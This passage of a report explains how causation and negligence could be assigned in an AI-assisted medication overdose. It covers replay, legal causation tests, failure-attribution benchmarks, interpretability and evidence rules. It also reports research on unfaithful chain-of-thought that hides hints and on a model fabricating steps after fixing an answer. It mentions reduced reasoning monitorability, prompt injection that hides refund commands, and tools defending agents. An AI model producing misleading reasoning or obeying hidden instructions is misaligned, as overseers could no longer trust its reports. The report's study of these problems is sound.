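Another difficulty is that replaying an early step also replays every random step after it. Suppose the language model writes a greeting to the pharmacist before it chooses the dose. Replaying from the greeting makes the model choose the dose again, so the greeting appears to matter. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) looks for the last step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains hidden instructions to issue a refund. The agent looks up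 the order, decides to refund and then issues the money. By this rule, the decision is the step that caused the refund, because issuing the money only carried it out. Shah has validated the method only on small artificial systems with known causes.

### When either error would have been enough

Accidents often involve more than one error. *VERSE* (2026) planted faults in successful agent runs and found that two faults together made 81.0% of the runs fail, a higher share than either fault alone.

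Suppose the nurse enters 154 kg and the language model also applies 0.2 mg per kilogram. The patient receives 30.8 mg an hour. Correcting the weight alone would leave 14 mg, and correcting the dose per kilogram alone would leave 15.4 mg. If anything above 12 mg would have caused the same injury, neither error passes the but-for test, and both the nurse and the model's developer could argue that their error made no difference. If the larger dose made the injury worse, each error would be a but-for cause of the additional harm.

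The best-known legal answer is the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s from work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough for the harm, but would not have been enough without it. For the nurse's error, one such set is a weight of 154 kg, a dose of at least the ordered 0.1 mg per kilogram, the pharmacist's approval and the disabled alarm. Without the weight, the rest would not guarantee an overdose. A similar set exists for the language model's error, so both errors are causes.

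In a formal counterpart from computer science, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl represent an accident as variables linked by equations and test whether changing one variable while holding some others fixed would have avoided the harm. This helps when another cause would have produced the same harm. Suppose the model in version C sets the pump to 7 mL an hour instead of the correct 3.5, and an outdated rule in the dosing software raises any rate below 5 mL to 7. The model's error fails the but-for test because the rule would have changed the correct rate to 7 anyway. But the rule never took effect in the real accident. If the investigator holds that fact fixed, correcting the model's answer prevents the overdose, so the model's error counts as the actual cause.

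Versions of the definition give different results when two errors were each enough to cause the harm. In the 2005 version, the investigator may also set other variables, within limits, to values they didn't have, so each error is a cause. In Halpern's 2015 version, the investigator may hold other variables only at their actual values, so the two errors together are one cause and each is part of it.

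Hana Chockler and Halpern used this framework to define a degree of responsibility. An error's degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the error becomes a but-for cause. When both the weight and the dose per kilogram are wrong, the investigator must correct one error before the other becomes a but-for cause, so *k* is 1 and each error has a degree of 1/2. If the vision model had also misread the label, any one of the three errors would have been enough for an overdose, and each would have a degree of 1/3.

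### Why a causal share is not a share of fault

Many accidents happen only when two failures combine. In version C, the patient receives 14 mg an hour only because the language model doubled the dose and the hospital had disabled the alarm (assuming someone would have heeded it). Correcting either failure prevents the harm, so each appears fully responsible, and the two effects add up to 200% of the harm.

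The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this double counting. It adds the failures one at a time in every possible order and assigns each failure its average contribution.

| Order in which the failures occur | Contribution of the model's error | Contribution of the disabled alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error, then disabled alarm | 0 | 1 |
| Disabled alarm, then model's error | 1 | 0 |
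| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In an artificial system where the harm required both of two errors and a third step was irrelevant, Shah's software estimated contributions of 0.44 and 0.45 for the errors and about 0 for the third step. The total was close to the theoretical value of 0.91, which is less than 1 because both errors would occur again in 9% of fresh runs.

The methods give different answers for the two kinds of accident:

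| | Either error is enough | Both errors are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither is a cause | Both are causes |
| NESS test | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley share | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

A Shapley share depends on how the investigator divides up the pipeline, which makes it unreliable as a percentage of liability. If the investigator counts the pharmacist's approval as a third necessary failure, alongside the model's error and the disabled alarm, each gets 1/3. The hospital runs the alarm and employs the pharmacist, so its total rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although nothing about the accident has changed. A developer could reduce its share by listing more of the hospital's safeguards.

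The calculation also does not account for whether anyone was careless. The nurse described earlier, who relied on a faulty scale, could get half of the causal share without being at fault. Negligence also depends on what a nurse or a developer should have foreseen, which a replay cannot show. Courts that set percentages of legal fault have to weigh conduct as well.

### How well automated tools find the faulty step

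A long run may contain dozens of steps, and replaying each of them many times takes a lot of computation. Researchers have therefore asked language models to find the error by reading the log. Who&When, released in 2025, was the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In each run, experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. According to Shah, the best reported accuracy at identifying the exact step is about 14%.

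Newer models alone have made little difference. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, gave three recent models the whole log at once. The models named the right agent about 62% of the time but the exact step only 15–18% of the time. Including exact matches, 61–73% of all answers fell within three steps of the right one. That may be good enough for a programmer looking for a bug, but a step three away in the pipeline can belong to another company's component.

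DeFA gets better results by tracing how information moves through a run. It maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, marks suspicious steps, follows their effects forward and then selects the decisive error. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked the film in tenth place when comparing two rankings, and a later step gave a wrong count. DeFA identified the second agent as the source of the error, as the experts had. Its best scores on Who&When were 72.3% for identifying the agent and 52.7% for identifying the exact step.

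On a sample from *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark, DeFA reached 85.4% and 80.3%. The benchmark contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), only errors that turned success into failure were kept, so the cause of each failure is known. Each failure is also labelled with one of 18 kinds of error, including errors of perception and reasoning. DeFA named the right kind in at most 41.0% of cases. Whether the model misread its input or reasoned badly from it matters a great deal for liability, and DeFA was worse at telling these apart than at finding the step. *VERSE* found that the kind of fault was easier to identify than its location, but it used broad categories and counted an answer as right if the fault was anywhere on a list of about three.

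High scores on inserted errors may not carry over to real accidents. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found clues in *Who&When Pro* that can reveal the answer. On another benchmark, it found that a simple classifier reading one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall only because its better results on inserted errors offset its worse results on failures that arose naturally.

Human experts also disagree about which step caused a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In et al., 2026), three experienced AI engineers independently reviewed 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one engineer blamed, 56.1% were blamed by only one and 16.2% by all three. The engineers disagreed partly because they had different views of how the agents should have approached the task. The paper concludes that benchmarks with one correct answer understate what models can do. In court,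 two competent experts could therefore read the same log and blame different components.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise the more basic objection that reading a log can't separate a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They examined a collection of attacks on AI agents in which 84.9% of the successful ones arrived through responses from online services. This doesn't show that the route is especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the tasks they could classify used it.

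*ReplayRCA* avoids expert labels by testing each diagnosis. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, chose repairs that raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the unchanged replay. Its lead over the other models was not statistically reliable, and for 5 of the 62 failures, no model found a repair that worked. Canale and Soulis also scored the models by how often they agreed with the step that most of the others chose. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on that measure but eighth at repairing failures. A successful repair is better evidence than agreement, but it doesn't prove that the repaired step was the original mistake, because changing a later action can also rescue a run.

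An automated diagnosis can help an investigator decide which steps to replay first, but it is weak evidence of causation until someone runs the replay.

### People in the chain

An investigator can restore a model to its earlier state but can't do the same with a pharmacist. The simplest substitute is to change the recorded approval to a refusal, which prevents the overdose in all three versions. *CausalFlow* (2026), a tool for analysing AI agents, treats a step as responsible if at least one replacement turns failure into success. Under that rule, the pharmacist would be responsible in every version, as would anyone else who could have stopped the pump.

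In negligence cases, courts make a narrower comparison, considering what would have happened if the pharmacist had taken reasonable care, which doesn't mean refusing every order. If reasonable care means comparing the screen with the doctor's order, a careful pharmacist would have prevented the overdose in version C but not in version B, where the screen looked right. In version A, the outcome depends on whether the screen also showed the earlier weight of 70 kg.

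The hospital could test this by showing other pharmacists the same screen among a batch of ordinary orders. It should not tell them about the accident, because an error is easier to find once someone knows it is there. Canale and Soulis observed this in the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol, which improved the success rate by 45.2 points when it reviewed failed runs afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it watched the same runs live without knowing how they would end. Three other models showed no significant difference.

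Few experiments include people among the possible culprits. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz et al., 2026) simulates a clinic that uses a robot to help children with cerebral palsy walk. Three AI agents act as a diagnosing doctor, a head of rehabilitation and a physiotherapist. The researchers inserted errors by each agent, a false reading from the robot, and a parent who pressed for more sessions than the treatment plan allowed. The agents then reviewed their own work, read and discussed one another's reports, and voted on who was to blame. The best model identified the culprit in 68% of cases with one error, but the exact combination of culprits in only 29% of cases with several.

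The procedure strongly affected whether agents blamed the parent. When the best model's agents voted directly from the log, they missed the parent in all ten trials where the parent's error was the only one. When each agent first wrote an independent review, they identified the parent in all ten. Discussion lowered that model's overall accuracy, which was 63% without it and 42% under the full procedure. The other two models almost never blamed the parent under the full procedure.

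A single model reading the whole log almost never traced an error to the diagnosing doctor, whose work came first. It usually attributed the error to a later step or found no fault. Together, the three models tested this way gave the exact answer in 3 of 180 trials involving the doctor.

Other tools tend to err in the AI's favour. *Verifying the Verifiers* examined whether the agent or the task was defective in failed software tasks. A strong model that could run the code agreed closely with human reviewers, but weaker models too often attributed the failure to the task and produced plausible defences of the agent. A party that offers an automated diagnosis as evidence should therefore report how often the tool wrongly attributes errors to people and how often to software.

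## What model explanations and interpretability can prove

A replay of version C shows that the language model's figure of 0.2 mg per kilogram caused the overdose, but not why the model used that figure. The reason can change who is liable. Suppose the full log shows that the dosing software sent the model the doctor's order for 0.1 mg, an old hospital protocol with a dose of 0.2 mg, and a standing instruction to follow hospital protocols where they apply. The model may have misread the order, or read everything correctly and wrongly concluded that the protocol overrode it. If the standing instruction was bad, the software's maker may be liable. The model may also have learned the 0.2 mg figure in training, and the match with the protocol may be a coincidence.

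Four kinds of evidence bear on this, and most of them require more access than a hospital has.

| Evidence | Question it could help to answer | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's written reasoning | Where did 0.2 mg come from? | The full reasoning text |
| Tests of which inputs moved the output | Did someone instruct the model badly? | The ability to rerun the model many times |
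| Internal activations | Did the model misread the order or reason badly from it? | The model's weights, the numbers that training sets |
| Training-data attribution | Did someone train the model badly? | The weights and the training data |

### The model's written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The investigator looks for the line where 0.2 mg first appears. "The doctor ordered 0.2" would suggest a misreading, while "the protocol replaces the order" would suggest bad reasoning or a bad instruction. This works only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) disputes the assumption, common in medicine, that chains of thought are faithful. Of the 42 medical AI papers it sampled, 16 treated a chain of thought as a way to make a model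 interpretable.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When the cue changed the answer, a second model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model without the reasoning training. The rate depended heavily on the cue. R1's rate was 25% when a black square marked the suggested option, and every model's rate was close to zero when the user doubted its first answer.

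Anthropic's researchers ran a similar study in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives their disclosure rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and notes that the unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer. Young then tested the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions, and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final answers, so a hospital that logs only the answer would lose most of the disclosures.

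These percentages also depend on the scoring method. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young reports that the model Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under one method and seventh under another.

A missing acknowledgement isn't conclusive either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, treats the written reasoning as a scratchpad that helps a model with long problems, rather than as a full account of how it reasoned. On that view, the written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. The infusion calculation takes one multiplication and one division,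 which a current model can do without writing anything down, so the reasoning in version C would be fairly weak evidence.

Planted hints are artificial, although *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too, at low rates. The tests also need models to fall for the hints, and newer models do so less often when the hint is wrong. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether an explanation helps to predict what a model will do next. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

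(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score would be 33%, because accuracy rose by 10 of a possible 30 percentage points. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. However, 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The replacements did nearly as well. For the Claude 4.5 family, they scored 28.0%, against 30.2% for the models' own explanations. The difference was consistent across families, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that another model's lack. But most of the predictive value came from having a sensible explanation of the answer, which an unrelated model could also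 write. In court, that would be a reason not to trust an explanation merely because it fits the answer.

Written reasoning has become less reliable in some of the newest models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what the leading developers have disclosed. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what its reasoning text contains. A model would probably need that control to mislead deliberately, but having it doesn't show that the text is misleading.

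Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful, and an investigator could test for each in version C. First, the text may justify an answer that was already fixed. The investigator can remove the protocol and, if the dose changes, check whether the original reasoning mentioned the protocol's influence. Second, the text may serve as working space without reflecting the real computation. The investigator can change 0.2 to 0.1 halfway through the reasoning and let the model continue. If the pump rate stays at 7 mL an hour, the written step did not determine the answer. Third, the exact wording may carry hidden content, which the investigator can test for by paraphrasing the text, since a paraphrase would disrupt that content. These tests check the reason the model gave, while ordinary replay tests the inputs.

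All three need the raw text, which developers have reason to withhold because competitors could train their own models on it. Davies and Bearman recommend giving access to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers. An injured patient's expert would probably still need a court order to see it.

### Tests of which inputs moved the output

Input attribution extends replay from one change to many. The investigator removes or alters parts of the input in different combinations, records how the output changes, and gives each part a score. In version C, this could separate the effect of the hospital's protocol from that of the software maker's instruction. With invented figures, 100 runs of each combination might give these results:

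| Text sent along with the doctor's order | Overdoses in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Neither the protocol nor the instruction | 2 |
| Instruction only | 2 |
| Protocol only | 12 |
| Both | 72 |

Shapley shares, which are not percentages of fault, attribute (10 + 70) / 2 = 40 of the 70 extra overdoses to the protocol and (0 + 60) / 2 = 30 to the instruction. The table is more useful than these shares. Removing either text prevents most of the overdoses, so replays that each remove one text would identify both as causes. Only the full set of runs shows that the instruction was harmless by itself and that the protocol was a modest hazard until someone told the model to follow it. This favours bad instruction as the explanation, though the model's developer would still have to answer for the 12 overdoses.

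The number of combinations doubles with each extra passage, so 20 passages have more than a million. SHAP, a popular tool, estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations. Another tool, LIME, makes many small changes around the original input and fits a simple formula to the results. For images, gradient methods calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output and display the results as a heat map. In version B, a map might show that the vision model's reading depended on a glare spot beside the number. If the map highlighted the number itself, the investigator would learn little, because a model that misreads a number depends on those pixels as much as one that reads it correctly.

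Some of these methods have failed basic checks. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image model's weights with random ones and found that certain heat maps hardly changed, so those maps could not have shown what the model had learned. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that decided on race alone but relied on harmless features when given the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, and the tools often ranked those harmless features first. A defendant that supplies the model for testing could use the same method, which is a reason to test with realistic inputs from the hospital's records.

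*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) proposes a common standard for judging attribution scores and models' own explanations. A second model predicts how the original model would answer a changed question, once with the explanation and once without it, much as in Mayne and colleagues' test. A court could use this method to compare rival experts' methods on the model in dispute.

### Examining the model's internal activations

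When a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. The simplest way to study them is with a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect specific information in them. A probe might show that the activations contained the doctor's 0.1 mg, but not that the model used it.

In 2025 Anthropic published a more ambitious method, attribution graphs, in two papers. In *Circuit Tracing*, the researchers first train a replacement for parts of the model that imitates them but breaks their activity into features people can often label, such as "Texas" or "capital city". They run a prompt through it, calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and discard the weak connections. The remaining connections form a diagram of the likely route from input to answer. The researchers then suppress or boost a feature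 in the original model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. In another case, a user suggested an answer to a math problem that the model couldn't do. The model's written steps looked like an ordinary calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes it as settling on the final number and then finding steps that led there.

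The researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only part of the mechanism. That may be enough for research, where one can choose which prompts to study, but an investigator has only the prompt from the accident.

For version C, unlike replay, a graph could address whether the order's 0.1 mg had any effect inside the model when it produced 0.2. If it had none, the model failed to take in the order, which is closer to a perception error. If the 0.1 had an effect but the protocol had a stronger one, that would be a reasoning flaw, unless the standing instruction told the model to use the protocol's figure.

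The investigator could also study the actual event more closely than a fresh run allows. If they have the exact model and the complete logged text, they can feed the same text back in and recompute the activations almost exactly as they were just before "0.2" appeared. This doesn't reproduce the random choice of the next word, but the model's probabilities show how likely each choice was.

A graph of that moment would still fall short of proof. In Anthropic's tests, the replacement model chose the same next word as the original model only about half the time. The method corrects for this on the prompt under study by adding error terms, which stand for unexplained parts of the computation. The method also takes the model's attention as given, and attention determines which earlier words the model draws on. In version C, the central question may be why the model drew on the protocol instead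 of the order, and the graph would not explain that.

Suppressing a feature provides better evidence. If doing so cut the overdoses from 72 to 9 in 100 runs, the excess fraction would be (0.72 − 0.09) / 0.72 = 0.88. That would be strong evidence that the feature matters for this input, if suppressing it disturbed nothing else. It would not show that the analyst had labelled the feature correctly, or that no other route would have given the same dose. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* treats the graphs as a source of hypotheses to test. An expert who expects to testify should write down the predicted effect before each test, suppress unrelated features of similar strength for comparison, and have the features labelled by someone who doesn't know which party would benefit.

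Access again limits who can do this. Anthropic (2025) released tools for drawing attribution graphs of popular open-weight models. If the language model in version C were one of those, the hospital's own expert could examine it. With a closed model, the hospital would depend on the developer, which may be a defendant. Newer designs may also need new tools. Davies and Bearman cite press reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped transformer", which can do more reasoning without producing it as text.

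### Tracing an output to training data

Replay starts after training, so it can't show whether a developer's data taught the model the wrong dose. The direct test would be to remove a document, train the model again and rerun the accident, but training a large model costs far too much for that. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

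change in loss on the output ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(output)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(document)

The loss *L* measures how improbable a text is under the model, and *n* is the number of training documents. The gradient ∇*L* describes how small changes to the model's weights would affect that loss, and *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves around the finished model. The investigator computes the gradient for the output "0.2 mg" and for each candidate document, then ranks the documents by the resulting score. A large positive score means that the model would have been less likely to produce "0.2 mg" without that document.

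Koh and Liang checked their estimates by retraining a small image classifier without selected examples. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. Later studies found the estimates much less reliable for deeper networks. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to models with up to 52 billion weights, which are too expensive to retrain for this check. They found that influence was usually spread over many documents, so an expert could rarely testify that one bad document caused the 0.2. Such testimony may not be necessary, since a claim of careless training would usually concern how the developer selected and checked its data overall.

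OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds word-for-word matches between the output of the institute's open models and their training text. A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase from that text, but doesn't prove that it did. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models.

In version C, comparing two versions of the model might be more informative than either method. Suppose the maker of the dosing software had further trained a general language model on its own dosing examples. The investigator could run the accident's input through both the original model and the further-trained one. If only the further-trained model produced 0.2 mg, the investigator would have reason to examine the maker's examples before the original developer's.

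### How courts would test the evidence

In US federal courts, expert testimony about model explanations or interpretability findings must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993, judges have also considered the method's known error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether it is testable, peer reviewed, and accepted in its field.

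Replay fits these criteria well, because the other side can repeat it and count the failures. The error rate for interpretability is harder to establish, because nobody has a known correct account of a large model's internal reasoning to check the results against. Anthropic's "about a quarter" is the share of prompts on which the researchers felt they had learned something, not how often a finished graph is right. Disclosure rates for written reasoning have been measured, but they vary with the model, the hint and the scorer, so an expert would need figures for the model that was used, on similar tasks.

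Judges may also exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great, as the Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* in 1997. An expert could more easily defend saying that a graph was consistent with the model following the protocol than saying that the graph proved it.

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by offering an AI system's analysis without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes for the federal courts, gives the example of a lay witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program. Its proposed Rule 707 would hold such evidence to the standards of Rule 702. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces the earlier wording, which covered "machine-generated evidence" and exempted basic scientific instruments. After mixed public comments, the committee redrafted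 the rule in May 2026 to cover products of AI and require notice to the other side. The redraft would also ordinarily require an expert, but allow other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances.

The committee did not put the new draft forward. In June, the Standing Committee above it sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether the courts need the rule, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

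If Rule 707 ever takes effect, it would probably cover an automated diagnosis of the infusion log that a party offered without an expert. The reasoning text the model wrote during the accident is different because it is part of the event, like the pump rate. Asking the model afterwards why it chose 0.2 mg would produce a new text. A party that offered this text as the true explanation would be using the model as a witness that the other side couldn't cross-examine.

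Many continental European courts use judge-appointed experts in technical disputes. In Germany, the court normally selects the expert, and judges treat a report that one party commissioned as part of that party's argument. A French judge can appoint an expert before any lawsuit begins if someone has a legitimate reason to establish the facts. The parties comment on the examination as it proceeds, and the expert's conclusions don't bind the judge. Neither country has a preliminary reliability test like the one in Rule 702, so a new method is more likely to reach the judge, who decides how much weight it deserves.

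This arrangement could suit an AI accident. One expert could ask the hospital and all three suppliers for access and run replays on terms everyone had seen in advance. But much would depend on the expert's choice of method, and a court might struggle to find an independent specialist in a technique a developer invented.

### Whether liability needs interpretability

One view is that courts can't assign responsibility fairly for a system that nobody can explain. For example, a pump controlled by a model runs at the same speed whether the model misread the order, overrode it or obeyed a bad instruction, but a different company may be liable in each case. Under the draft note to Rule 707, which reflects some of this caution, a judge should usually find that a party has not shown an AI result to be reliable if nobody can explain how the process reached it.

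The opposing view is that courts have never needed to see inside the things they judge. They decide whether a driver was careless from how the person drove, without examining the driver's brain, and they can hold a drug company liable even when scientists don't fully understand how the drug works. Under the same draft note, a party can also make up for the lack of an explanation with an expert's account of how the system was trained and validation studies that show a low error rate. By the same logic, a patient could use the model's high error rate on correct orders to show that it failed, whatever the reason for the errors. Where even that is impossible, some legal systems let a presumption replace the missing proof.

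The second view is stronger for the patient's own claim. The patient has to connect the overdose to someone's product or conduct, and can usually do so with the log and a replay, without an attribution graph. These also require less access, since anyone with the weights needed to draw a graph could also rerun the model. Interpretability is more relevant to the later dispute between the software's maker and the language model's developer, once a replay has shown that the protocol, the instruction and the model's response to them all contributed. Even in that dispute, a judge could learn more from what each company knew about conflicting doses and whether it had tested for them.

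## Judging the negligence of users, deployers and developers

A court assesses negligence separately for each party, and what each company knew and tested is part of the evidence. A replay can show that a nurse, a pharmacist, a hospital and two software firms all contributed to an overdose, yet the court may find several of them careless, or none. The court considers what care each party owed, what that party failed to do, whether this kind of harm was foreseeable, and whether someone's later act broke the causal link to the injury.

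### How much care is enough

Reasonable care doesn't mean preventing every accident. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a hospital gives 50,000 AI-calculated infusions a year. Without further safeguards, five of them end in an overdose, at an average loss of $400,000.

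| Precaution | Yearly cost | Overdoses prevented per year | Loss avoided | Careless to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose alarm | $200,000 | 4 | $1,600,000 | Yes |
| Second pharmacist for every infusion, on top of the alarm | $1,000,000 | 0.5 | $200,000 | No |

A hospital that took every precaution the formula requires would still overdose one patient a year. Courts seldom have figures this precise, but lawyers on both sides argue about the same quantities.

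Common practice in a field is evidence of reasonable care, and courts give it particular weight in medicine, but it isn't always decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, even though few operators supplied them.

Foreseeability depends more on the kind of harm than on exactly how it came about. In the Scottish case *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A child knocked one in, and an explosion that nobody could have predicted caused severe burns. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) notes that developers often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. By the reasoning in *Hughes*, an injured patient needs to show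 only that a wrong dose was a foreseeable result of the carelessness, not that anyone could have predicted how the model would arrive at 0.2 mg.

A later act breaks the chain of causation only if it was well outside what the earlier party should have expected. It is quite ordinary for a pharmacist to overlook a nurse's typing error, so the pharmacist's approval would not normally excuse the nurse or the hospital. They probably would be excused if someone noticed the overdose and deliberately ran the pump anyway.

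### When people enter bad data

In version A, the nurse typed 154 into a field for kilograms. Courts compare the nurse with a competent colleague and don't excuse inexperience, so even a momentary slip can be negligent. The harm was foreseeable because the dose depended on the weight. The Pennsylvania nurse with the faulty scale, who had weighed the patient twice, would have a good defence.

A nurse's carelessness doesn't excuse careless design of the form. Designers and deployers have to expect bad input when the mistake is common and checking for it would be a small burden compared with the injury. Entering pounds as kilograms is a well-documented mistake, and software can easily compare a new weight with the last one. Neither the hospital nor the maker of the dosing software could convincingly call this error a surprise.

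The same reasoning applies to hostile input. Hilbert calls talking models out of their safeguards a sport, and calls prompt injection, which hides commands in text that a model will read, an established discipline. Responsibility may shift towards the person who does this, but Hilbert considers the company still liable if its safeguards were inadequate. A firm that sells an assistant for reading email should expect some strangers to send it hidden commands, but it is much less obvious that a hospital should expect a nurse to make up a patient's weight to cause an overdose.

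A user may give an AI agent a goal and leave most of the steps open. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that the user may then not have fully chosen the harmful path, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Yao distinguishes agents that drift on their own, agents that serve only as tools, and agents that plan with the user. For tools, Yao would keep the ordinary rules on defects and warnings. For joint planning, Yao draws on how courts treat people who act in concert. A court therefore has reason to read the whole conversation, since a user who helped work out a harmful plan is in a different position from one who only asked for a result.

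### When people rely on an AI output

Whether a person reasonably relied on an output depends mainly on how easily they could have checked it, what reason they had to doubt it, and whether checking was their job. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by it. The lawyers could have checked each citation in minutes. Pearson (2026) contrasts professional carelessness with the case of a hypothetical elderly blogger who uses AI, perhaps unknowingly, to gather news and posts a scandalous falsehood it made up. The blogger has less reason to distrust the software, although anyone about to publish a damaging accusation has some reason to check it.

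By this standard, the pharmacist was probably careless in version C, because comparing the screen with the doctor's order would have taken seconds. The approval in version B was reasonable unless the hospital's procedure required looking at the bag.

Experiments suggest that even conscientious reviewers miss many AI errors. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 20% for the least experienced, 25% for the middle group and 45% for the most experienced.

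Showing the reviewer an explanation of the model's prediction may not help much. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians online cases of acute respiratory failure to diagnose. Their accuracy was 73% unaided. It fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and was still 9.1 points below the unaided level when they also saw heat maps that revealed what the model was basing its predictions on.

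Reviewers also do worse when errors are rare. In a 2013 experiment, Karla Evans and colleagues slipped mammograms with known cancers into radiologists' normal workload, where cancer is uncommon, and the radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. They missed 12% when half the images in a set showed cancer. Improving a model could therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

All three experiments involved medical images, and a mismatch between two numbers on a screen should be easier to spot. The experiments still affect the legal analysis. A reviewer who misses an error that most competent colleagues would also miss has a good argument that they took reasonable care. A deployer that knows how often reviewers fail can't reasonably rely on a reviewer's signature as its only safeguard.

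### What deployers and developers should have done

The hospital controls the conditions in which everyone else works, because it chooses the software, sets the limits, trains the staff and decides how long a pharmacist has for each order. In the infusion example, its conduct is the hardest to defend because it switched off an alarm meant for exactly this danger.

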